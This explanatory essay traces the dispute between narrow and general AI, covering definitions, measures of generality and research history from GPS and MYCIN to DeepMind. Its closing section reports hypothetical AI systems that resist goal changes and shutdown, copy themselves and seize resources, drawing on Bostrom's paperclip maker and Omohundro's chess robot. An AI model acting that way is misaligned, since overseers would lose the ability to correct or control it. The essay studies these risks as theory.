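# General and narrow AI: the history of the dispute and the argument that narrow systems are safer

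## What makes an AI system narrow or general

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system is competent only in one task or a small, fixed set of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most cognitive tasks, including ones its makers never planned for. Many systems now in use fall somewhere in between, including the chat models that draft letters, write code and answer medical questions. Researchers have long disagreed over which kind to build and which is safer, partly because people use the word "narrow" to mean at least four different things.

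### How a system gets its abilities

Most AI systems today learn from data, unlike a conventional program, which is a list of instructions. They are neural networks, mathematical structures whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well at some task. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives the example of image recognition in *Keep the Future Human*. The network assigns a probability to each possible label for a picture, and training adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct label would get a higher probability next time. Training repeats this step a huge number of times.

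A general-purpose model is trained on broad data, and people can use it for many tasks without rebuilding it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand well-written legal summaries. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Developers often make one by giving a general-purpose model tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs.

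### Four meanings of "narrow"

Most often, calling a system narrow means that it has a narrow domain, so it knows about and can act on only a limited range of things. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. A system with a narrow domain can still be unpredictable move by move. Nobody can foresee the moves of a top chess program, since anyone who could would be able to beat it, but Aguirre observes that the program will not generally do anything except play chess.

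A narrow goal is a single simple objective that a system pursues, however broad its knowledge and powers. Legg and Hutter's theory shows that a system with a narrow goal can work in many domains. Their imagined agent receives a stream of numbers, called rewards, and its one unchanging goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Even the most general agent that the theory allows has this goal. Whoever designs the agent's surroundings decides what earns reward, so the agent may have to win a game in one place and solve a puzzle in another.

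A system that works in a narrow domain can also have complex goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate four systems on separate scales from 0 to 5. Waymo's driverless car gets 4 for goal complexity, since it balances safety, speed and comfort while it plans a route and obeys traffic rules. It gets only 2 for generality, because it operates only on the road. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chat model, gets 3 for both.

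Training can be narrow too, when a system practises only one task. Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and some people have called them narrow AI for that reason. Aguirre's argument that this label is misleading seems right. Predicting the next line of a proof, a contract or a recipe takes some grasp of mathematics, law or cooking, so training on this one task with varied text produces a system with many skills. Later training, in which people reward the model for doing well at many kinds of tasks, makes it broader still.

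A general method can also produce a narrow result. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes a learning system from the program it produces. The same training procedure may be able to learn many games, but a network trained on a single game is a program for that game.

A company can also use a broad model for a narrow purpose. A shop may set up a chat model to answer only questions about returned goods. It is fair to call that service "narrow AI", but not the model underneath, which still holds whatever it learned about chemistry or tax law. The service is narrow because of its instructions, tools and setting, all of which the operator can change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a related point that two agent products with the same underlying model can have very different profiles, depending on the environment and tools that developers give them.

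### Autonomy, generality and competence

AI systems differ in more than breadth. Aguirre draws three overlapping circles for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). The initials spell AGI, which Aguirre suggests reading as "autonomous general intelligence", a system in the region where all three circles overlap. Aguirre's policy proposals aim to keep AI out of that region. Many systems have only one of the three properties. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, gives the examples of a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go (competent).

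The table applies the three properties to six kinds of system. Competence here means skill at whatever the system does, so Deep Blue's rating covers only chess.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Low: picks its own moves, but only in a chess game | Low: one game | Very high |
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Low: gives a prediction to a researcher | Low: one scientific problem | Very high |
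| Robotic lawn mower | High: works unattended | Low: one chore | Low |
| Self-driving car | High: drives without a person at the wheel | Low to medium: driving and navigation | High |
| Chat model | Low: replies when a user writes | High: many subjects and kinds of task | High but uneven |
| Coding agent | Medium to high: edits files and runs programs, with or without approval | High in the underlying model, though the product serves one trade | High |

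These ratings are rough, and autonomy is the hardest to rate. *Engineering the future* treats AlphaGo as narrow and very controllable, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it 3 out of 5 for autonomy, above ChatGPT-3.5, which gets 2. Both judgements are defensible, because AlphaGo chooses its moves without human approval but plays only on a simulated board, where it can affect nothing beyond the result of the game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a separate scale, efficacy, to rate how much a system can change its surroundings, and on it AlphaGo gets 1 and the Waymo car gets 4. Aguirre's diagram has no circle for efficacy, so anyone who uses it to call a system "highly autonomous" still needs to say what the system can affect.

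Developers also have more choice over how autonomous a system is than over how general it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) takes one imaginary agent, holds its model, tools and surroundings fixed, and describes five ways of running it, each with a different role for the user. A coding agent that asks permission before every change may contain the same model as one that works through the night unattended. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores are consistent with this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later chat model with access to tools, scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but the same on generality.

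### Generality as a matter of degree

*Levels of AGI* (2023), an influential scheme by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides performance into several levels but breadth into only two categories, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way split and replaced it with a series of levels. A working system at the lowest level has mastered one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the skill even to a closely related task. The higher levels are, in order, mastery of a family of related tasks (such as board games), success across several different domains, success across most human cognitive domains, and success across all of them.

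Intermediate cases show why two categories are too few. MuZero, a DeepMind system, learns to play a variety of games. Nobody disputes what it can do, but Aguirre lists it as general-purpose AI alongside GPT-4, while the wording of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-rung ladder would put it on or near the second rung.

Chollet's scale measures how unfamiliar a situation can become before a system fails. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible position does not generalise at all, because it never faces an unforeseen situation. An image classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs, after training on many similar ones, generalises locally. A robot that could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee would generalise broadly, because it could handle a whole field of activity, including situations its makers did not foresee. The highest level is the ability to handle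 entirely new kinds of task that share only abstract features with past ones. In 2019, Chollet wrote that only humans and possibly other animals had this ability. A system could have a thousand skills and still rank low on this scale if its developers had trained it on each one.

### Two ways to measure generality

Legg and Hutter begin with an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that takes in an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. One of their examples is a guessing game with two coins, in which the player says how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to say "one" every time. With heavily biased coins it may be "none" or "two", and an intelligent player would notice the bias after some rounds and switch.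 The measure imagines the agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, and adds up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so one with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes an agent's universal intelligence, roughly, as the sum of how well it does in all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The sum needs some weighting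 because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they want to reward agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they have seen.

Deep Blue does very badly on this measure. It gets a high reward at chess, but the measure gives little weight to environments as complex as chess, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learning program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten this program takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere, so it outranks Deep Blue. That order seems correct for a measure of breadth, though it would be absurd if the measure were of skill.

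Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, add that no machine with finite resources could be strong across such a vast range. This is a stronger objection to universal intelligence as an engineering goal than as a measure, since a measure can rank weak agents as well as perfect ones.

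Chollet's proposal begins with the objection that AI researchers mostly measure skill. With enough built-in knowledge or practice data, developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a given task without making it better at learning the next one. We can safely infer some general intelligence from a person's skill at chess, because the person had to learn the game, but not from a machine's skill if its programmers supplied the knowledge.

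Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks new to both, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. To make such comparisons fair, Chollet designed a set of abstract puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with, for example that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. In the third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the puzzles are turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out even the aim. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities tested as exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution.

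The two measures differ in scope and in how they treat built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter's formula does not consider how an agent acquired its abilities, so a program with ready-made answers for a great many simple environments would score well, whereas Chollet would discount those answers. Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale for all possible minds and argues that tasks relevant to humans are the only range that anyone can meaningfully test at present.

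### Why no agreed threshold exists

If generality comes in degrees, AGI needs a cut-off, but researchers disagree about where to put it and what to measure. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was tested against several families of definition, and only a definition based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on a profile of human mental abilities, levels of capability or skill acquisition did not, and an economic definition gave no answer without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, and newer systems might change individual verdicts. The disagreement does not depend on the date, however, because the definitions measure different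 things.

Even definitions of AGI that sound alike leave a lot open. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks or what working conditions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires autonomy and excludes unpaid work. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above the level of top experts in essentially every cognitive task, and concedes that no human would qualify. The definition can also have financial consequences. Aguirre cites leaked documents that reportedly defined AGI, in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

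Researchers disagree about whether humans are a good standard for generality. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that people are specialists who don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is the best human chess player, yet ordinary software beats him easily. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Chollet had already granted much of this in 2019, calling human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense, but he still used it as the reference point. On that view, "human-level" is a point on the scale that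 matters to people, not a natural boundary that a test could find.

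## How AI research divided over general intelligence

The founders of AI research saw no need to distinguish general AI from narrow AI, because nearly all of them wanted a general machine. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) planned a two-month, ten-person study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to build machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought the group could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in a single summer.

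The proposal was less foolish than it now sounds. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that the proposers had long experience of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. Computers were already doing mathematics that had previously required highly skilled people. Nobody yet knew that understanding an ordinary English sentence would be far harder for a computer than doing a page of calculations. The field split over the next two decades, as programs written for one subject began to work while general ones did not.

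### The General Problem Solver

In August 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, wrote it with Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. According to *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), Laird and Rosenbloom's history of Newell's research, everything in the program was specific to propositional logic, the algebra of "and", "or" and "if". Newell, Shaw and Simon did not want to keep writing a separate program for each subject. They asked students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and noticed that the students often chose a step because it would bring them closer to the goal. In 1957 they began to build this habit into a new program, the General Problem Solver (GPS).

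They called the method means-ends analysis. Their 1959 paper in the magazine Computers and Automation introduces it with the example of a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and wants is one of distance, which a car can change. The car needs a new battery to start, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop. At each step the parent finds a difference, looks for something that reduces it, and treats any obstacle as a new problem of the same kind.

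GPS did this with symbols. In one of the paper's problems, the task is to turn "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", where the letters stand for any statements. The program had twelve rules for rewriting expressions and a table showing which rules affect which kinds of difference.

| Current expression | Difference from the target | Rule applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and (if not-P then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of an "and" | (if not-P then Q) and R |
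| (if not-P then Q) and R | The left part has "if" where the target has "or" | Rewrite "if A then B" as "not-A or B" | (P or Q) and R |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of an "or" | (Q or P) and R |

In the middle step, A stands for not-P, so "not-A" means "not-not-P", which is P. Before finding that rule, GPS tried one that works only on expressions that already contain "or". To use it, GPS would first have had to remove the same difference it was already trying to remove. The program tests for such circles, so it dropped the attempt. The whole solution took 16 goals and subgoals, and a short trigonometric identity took 33.

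Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program general because they had separated the problem-solving method from the subject matter, so the core contained nothing about logic. To apply GPS to a new subject, a programmer had to supply the objects, the rules, the kinds of difference and a ranking of the differences by how hard they were to remove. The version that Newell (1963) documented in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* had complete information for only two subjects, symbolic logic and a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals crossing a river. Much of the intelligence in a solution therefore came from the person who set up the problem, which Laird and Rosenbloom list among the program's weaknesses.

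The other great weakness was the size of the search. If twelve rules are available at every step, there are 1,728 sequences of three steps and about 62 billion of ten. Means-ends analysis skips most of them, but it looks only one step ahead, so it can remove the most obvious difference and still head into a dead end. Newell, Shaw and Simon added a planning method that ignored some details, solved the simplified problem and used that solution to break the real one into parts. Splitting a ten-step search into two searches of five steps cuts the total from about 62 billion sequences to about half a million. But a plan can fail once the details return, as the first plan in the paper's example did.

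The program also ran out of memory quickly. By Newell's figures, each goal took 100 to 150 words of computer memory, and the working space was at most 16,000 words. That left room for about 100 to 160 goals, before counting the expressions themselves, although the program could move some goals to slower storage. A bigger computer would not have helped much, because each extra step in a solution can multiply the work by the number of available rules.

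People who are good at trigonometry know tricks such as "reduce everything to sines and cosines". The 1959 paper on GPS predicts that, beyond a certain point, the program would have to spend most of its effort discovering such tricks for each subject. GPS never learned to do this on any scale. Writing the tricks in by hand was much easier, but it produced a program that worked in only one subject.

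### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the question of generality became one of public funding. The Science Research Council, which funded most university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI work and asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey it. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the Council published his survey with replies from other scientists. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973) became the best-known attack on AI research of its time.

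Lighthill sorted the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain and mind, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mostly of robots and programs for toy problems. He thought the practical work and the brain models had produced some respectable results, but he doubted that the bridge was worth building. He attributed the field's disappointments generally to the combinatorial explosion, the same runaway growth in possibilities that had caused GPS to fail. Workers in automation had hoped for widely applicable methods, but in twenty-five years they had found that programs succeeded only when their designers built in a lot of detailed knowledge about the problem.

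Lighthill's best example of success was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from mass spectrometer readings. It did relatively well because its makers had studied in great detail how a compound's structure affects its spectrum. Machine translation had cost enormous sums and produced very little of use. Lighthill also compared AI with ordinary engineering, where an automatic landing system built with classical control methods could already land a large aircraft better than a pilot. The British authorities had required a failure rate below one in ten million before they certified it.

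John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth project, answered the landing example in a review of Lighthill's survey, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. The landing system works because radio signals fix the plane's position and someone guarantees a straight, clear runway. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip is a different problem, because the system would have to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from a road and check it for cows and potholes. McCarthy's reply is convincing on this point. Conventional engineering had succeeded by removing almost everything unexpected from the task. That is often an excellent approach, but it does little to show how to build a machine for places where the unexpected can't be removed.

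McCarthy also objected that Lighthill's three categories left out the study of problem solving for its own sake, which he said was what AI researchers mainly did, or should do. But he conceded that several "general schemes", including GPS, had not fulfilled their inventors' published predictions, and he asked the inventors of future schemes to express their hopes more cautiously. He had bet £250 that a chess program would play well above the level of an experienced amateur by 1978, and he lost.

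The report damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, which had paid for much of the early work, moved money towards projects with a clear military use during the 1970s. When large-scale British funding returned after a review in 1982, it was labelled "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". By then, researchers seeking funding had good reason to specify what knowledge their system would use and what job it would do.

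### MYCIN and the expert systems

The knowledge-based programs grew partly out of the work on GPS. Newell and Simon had become dissatisfied with having a single method control everything, and began to write knowledge as separate if-then rules, each applied whenever its conditions held. Laird and Rosenbloom report that Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford heard Newell lecture on such rules in 1967 and took the idea back to DENDRAL. Programs that imitate a specialist's judgement in this way became known as expert systems.

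MYCIN was the most carefully tested of these systems. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed it in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. One of its several hundred rules was roughly as follows: if the patient has a primary blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

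MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it found the rules whose conclusions named one and checked their conditions. If it lacked the information to check a condition, it looked for other rules that could supply it, and if there were none it prompted the doctor for it. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, it combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82. More supporting evidence raised the total, but never above 1. The doctor could also ask why the program needed a piece of information, and it would show the rule it was working on.

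Victor Yu and colleagues published a blinded test of MYCIN in 1979, in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*. For ten cases of meningitis, they collected treatment recommendations from MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from elsewhere judged every recommendation without knowing that one set came from a computer. They found MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time. The five faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, the treatments actually given scored 57.5%, and the student scored 30%.

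The program beat the best specialist by two judgements out of eighty, so the result is closer to a tie with the best doctors than a win over them. The judges evidently disagreed with one another too, since they approved of nobody's treatments more than two-thirds of the time. The result is still remarkable for a 1970s program, and GPS had never come close to matching specialists at any professional task.

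MYCIN could not reason about anything outside its field. McCarthy showed this in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) with the example of a patient who has cholera. MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. That would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of fluid loss long before the two weeks were up. A doctor would know to replace the fluids, but MYCIN had no representation of death or of a patient whose illness develops over time. It also could not learn from such a case, so someone would have had to interview more specialists, write new rules and check that they did not interfere with the old ones.

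The Stanford group removed MYCIN's medical rules so that the rest of the program could be reused for other subjects, and called the result EMYCIN, for "empty" or "essential" MYCIN. With rules about lungs added, it became PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests. GPS had been called "general" because it separated method from subject in the same way. Yet few people thought of EMYCIN as a step towards general intelligence, because by then it was clear that the method was easier to build than the knowledge.

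Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care, partly because a consultation meant a long typed session at a terminal. Businesses found more use for the approach. At Carnegie Mellon University, John McDermott built R1, later called XCON, which checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers and worked out which parts each customer needed and how they fitted together. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, the project was partly a response to teasing from Feigenbaum's group, who had pointed out that nobody at Carnegie Mellon had tried production rules on a real task. Digital credited the system with saving it tens of millions of dollars a year, and in the 1980s many companies started their own expert-system projects.

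Much of this business collapsed at the end of the decade. Rules were expensive to write and update, and the systems failed abruptly on cases their developers had not foreseen. The researchers who gained influence in the 1990s preferred programs that learned from data, but they too mostly worked on one task at a time.

### The complaint against specialisation

McCarthy remained the most persistent critic of this trend. His essay *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) grew out of his 1971 lecture for the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He wrote that AI's lack of generality had been obvious in 1958 and still was. One symptom was that adding a small ability to a program often meant rewriting it from the beginning. Another was that nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense facts that any program could use.

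The essay explains why such a store is hard to build. Suppose it contains the fact that birds can fly. Penguins can't, nor can dead birds, and no list of exceptions is ever complete. People assume that a bird can fly until they learn otherwise. A builder who leaves the top off a birdcage can't defend this by saying that the customer never mentioned flying. Ordinary logic does not allow such assumptions, because in it a new fact can never cancel an earlier conclusion. McCarthy spent years on forms of logic in which it can. These remained far from a working general program, and a sceptic could fairly say that his criticism was more convincing than his solution.

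In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher who had worked on one of the first mobile robots, complained that the field had shifted from programs with general problem-solving ability to "performance programs", which had great skill in a small area. He expected the field to return to general programs, and thought these would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

Ten years later, Nilsson's *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005) proposed measuring progress with the employment test, which counts the share of paid human jobs that machines can do acceptably. One could try to pass it by building a separate system for each of thousands of occupations, but Nilsson preferred a single system with substantial built-in abilities that people could then teach as they teach a new employee. The proposal answered the common objection that nobody could say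 what a general machine was for, but it did not explain how to build the initial abilities.

### The case for specialisation

The specialists had good reasons for working on narrow problems, and perhaps the best was that they could measure their progress. Two laboratories could run their speech recognisers on the same recordings and count the errors, and a funder could see whether the count fell from year to year. There was no comparable test of progress towards general intelligence. Legg and Hutter did not publish their formula for measuring it until 2007, and that formula cannot be computed.

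A field that rewards scores can accumulate good results without understanding most of them. McCarthy had already noticed this problem in his answer to Lighthill. He complained of papers that announced a computer had done something new but gave no coherent account of how. An AI newsletter printed the results of computer chess tournaments as though the programs were human players, without explaining why one of them had missed the right move.

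Specialised systems also had practical uses. In the 1990s, neural networks from Bell Labs read handwritten amounts on a sizeable share of the cheques that American banks processed. The banks did not need these networks to read other kinds of text. It was reasonable for companies and government departments to prefer such systems to general reasoners that worked on toy problems.

The field also had a record of optimistic predictions about general intelligence. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". In 1972, respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s. Armstrong and colleagues examined 257 predictions about AI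 made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates did not converge, and experts' dates were spread as widely as those of non-experts. More than a third of the forecasters predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time they were writing.

That record is a reason to distrust predicted dates for general AI, and it gave careful researchers a reason to avoid the subject. It is much weaker evidence that general AI could not be built. Armstrong and colleagues discuss Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who compared AI research to alchemy in 1965. Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism would fade, and gave good reasons, such as how much the meaning of a sentence depends on context. But he was quite wrong to suggest that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do.

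The specialists seem to have been mostly right about how to spend a research budget in 1975 or 1990, when several narrow methods improved with more effort and no general method did. This left open whether the same would always be true, and by the late 1990s few well-placed researchers were asking that question.

### How "narrow AI" and "AGI" became labels

People who still wanted to build general machines lacked a good name for them. "Strong AI" was one candidate, but the philosopher John Searle had used it in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. That claim is about understanding and consciousness, and a machine could do every human job without proving or disproving it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil still used "strong AI" for machines with the full range of human abilities, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he contrasted it with "narrow AI".

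The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud, who was worried about new weapons, used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Few AI researchers read the paper, and the phrase did not catch on.

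Others arrived at the same term about five years later. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin around 2002 on approaches to broad, human-level AI. Goertzel knew their working title, "Real AI", would cause trouble, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but thought none of the alternatives was better. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who wrote a chapter of the book, has also claimed that he helped choose the term. The book came out in 2007, and the first conference on AGI took place at the University of Memphis in 2008. The conference gave people who wanted to work on general systems somewhere to present their ideas, although they remained mostly absent from the large AI conferences.

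Goertzel had avoided the term "strong AI" because its opposite is "weak AI", and he thought it needlessly insulting to call Deep Blue weak when it played chess so well. He also admitted, as Chollet later did, that intelligence could be "general" only in a limited sense.

The new term still caused offence. Joanna Bryson, now a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, was working in AI research at the time, and told Scientific American that "AGI" was "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily divided researchers into those working towards a humanlike machine, whose work was seen as meaningful, and everyone else, whose more limited aims came to look frivolous. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the term more favourably in the same article. She says it was an attempt to return to the field's original goal, because some researchers thought their colleagues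 had lost sight of it by concentrating on single tasks such as games.

Both accounts are probably true, since a name that signalled a return to the field's real goal also implied that other researchers had been working on something else. Bryson is more convincing about the history. She points out that many of the "narrow" goals, such as teaching a computer to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence. Researchers learned a great deal from chess programs about searching through possible moves, and programs for draughts and backgammon were early successes for machines that learn from the results of their own play. The cheque-reading networks belonged to the same family as the image recognisers that transformed the field after 2012. None of this work looked like a route to general intelligence at the time, but it contributed more to later general systems than most of the work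 done under the AGI label in those years.

### DeepMind's general programme

Legg later wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines under Marcus Hutter, his co-author on universal intelligence. He then moved to University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and computer game designer. In 2010 they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman. The company's stated mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems. Hassabis and Legg have both recalled in interviews that most academics at the time did not take this aim seriously.

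DeepMind's founders raised money from private investors, including Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, so they did not need to persuade a research council or academic reviewers. They also addressed the specialists' strongest argument by testing their work on games, where anyone can read the score. Researchers usually wrote a separate program for each game. DeepMind's researchers wanted a single learning algorithm that would improve at any game they gave it, learning only from the picture on the screen and the score.

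## Why early safety writers feared machines with a narrow goal

DeepMind's game-playing project combined a general learning method with a very simple goal, a higher score. Several writers had already warned about much the same combination. They imagined a machine that understood the world well and could act in it, but whose makers had given it only one goal. The narrow goal was what worried them, and most had no objection to software with a narrow domain. People sometimes cite these warnings as arguments against narrow AI, but this is mostly a misreading. The oldest warning fits this account least well, because its examples include a bottle factory, whose domain is also narrow.

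### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the idea that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put into it, and that it must therefore always remain under their control.

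His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move using a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained or lost. From time to time it stopped playing and reviewed its past games, looking for the weights that best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who could no longer foresee its strategy despite having chosen the factors.

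Wiener also worried about speed. People control a machine by watching and correcting it, so if it works faster than they can follow, their corrections come too late. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", where a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. If people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they need to check before they start it that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

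None of this requires a general machine. The bottle factory need not know about anything except bottles, and a badly chosen target does the damage because nobody intervenes in time. Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons, which could also be narrow. It would have to learn from war games, since no country could survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might pursue a win under those rules even if the country did not survive. The factory can ruin only its owner, while the weapons machine could destroy a country, so the size of the disaster depends on what people connect the machine to. But Wiener expected the problem to get worse as machines became more intelligent, and compared them to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters.

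### Bostrom's paperclip maker

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) applied a similar warning to superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Such a mind need not have humanlike motives. Its top goal could be completely arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If a well-meaning team of programmers gave it that goal by mistake, it might turn the earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories.

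The story depends on the machine's breadth. To turn the earth into factories, the machine would have to know about mining, energy and engineering, and about the people who would try to stop it. A machine that had the same goal but could only bend wire would be ordinary factory equipment. Bostrom mentioned specialised superintelligences, which could think only about a restricted set of problems, but set them aside as a separate subject. He wanted the makers of a general superintelligence to give it a friendly goal, and concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if they built it, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could then protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons.

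Bostrom also explained why the machine would resist correction. If its top goal is X, and switching to Y would make X less likely, then the switch is a mistake by the standard of its current goal. Bostrom meant this partly as reassurance, since it implies that a machine with a friendly goal would stay friendly, but it also implies that a bad goal would be permanent.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, later turned these ideas into two general theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some of the same instrumental subgoals, such as acquiring resources, because these are useful for many different final goals. The best-known argument for such subgoals is about a robot that plays chess.

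### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, presented that argument at the 2008 Memphis conference on AGI. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his presentation, describes a chess robot that would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, even though nobody had programmed it to do any of these things. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) specifies the robot's goal more exactly as winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot has a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and it picks the action with the highest expected number.

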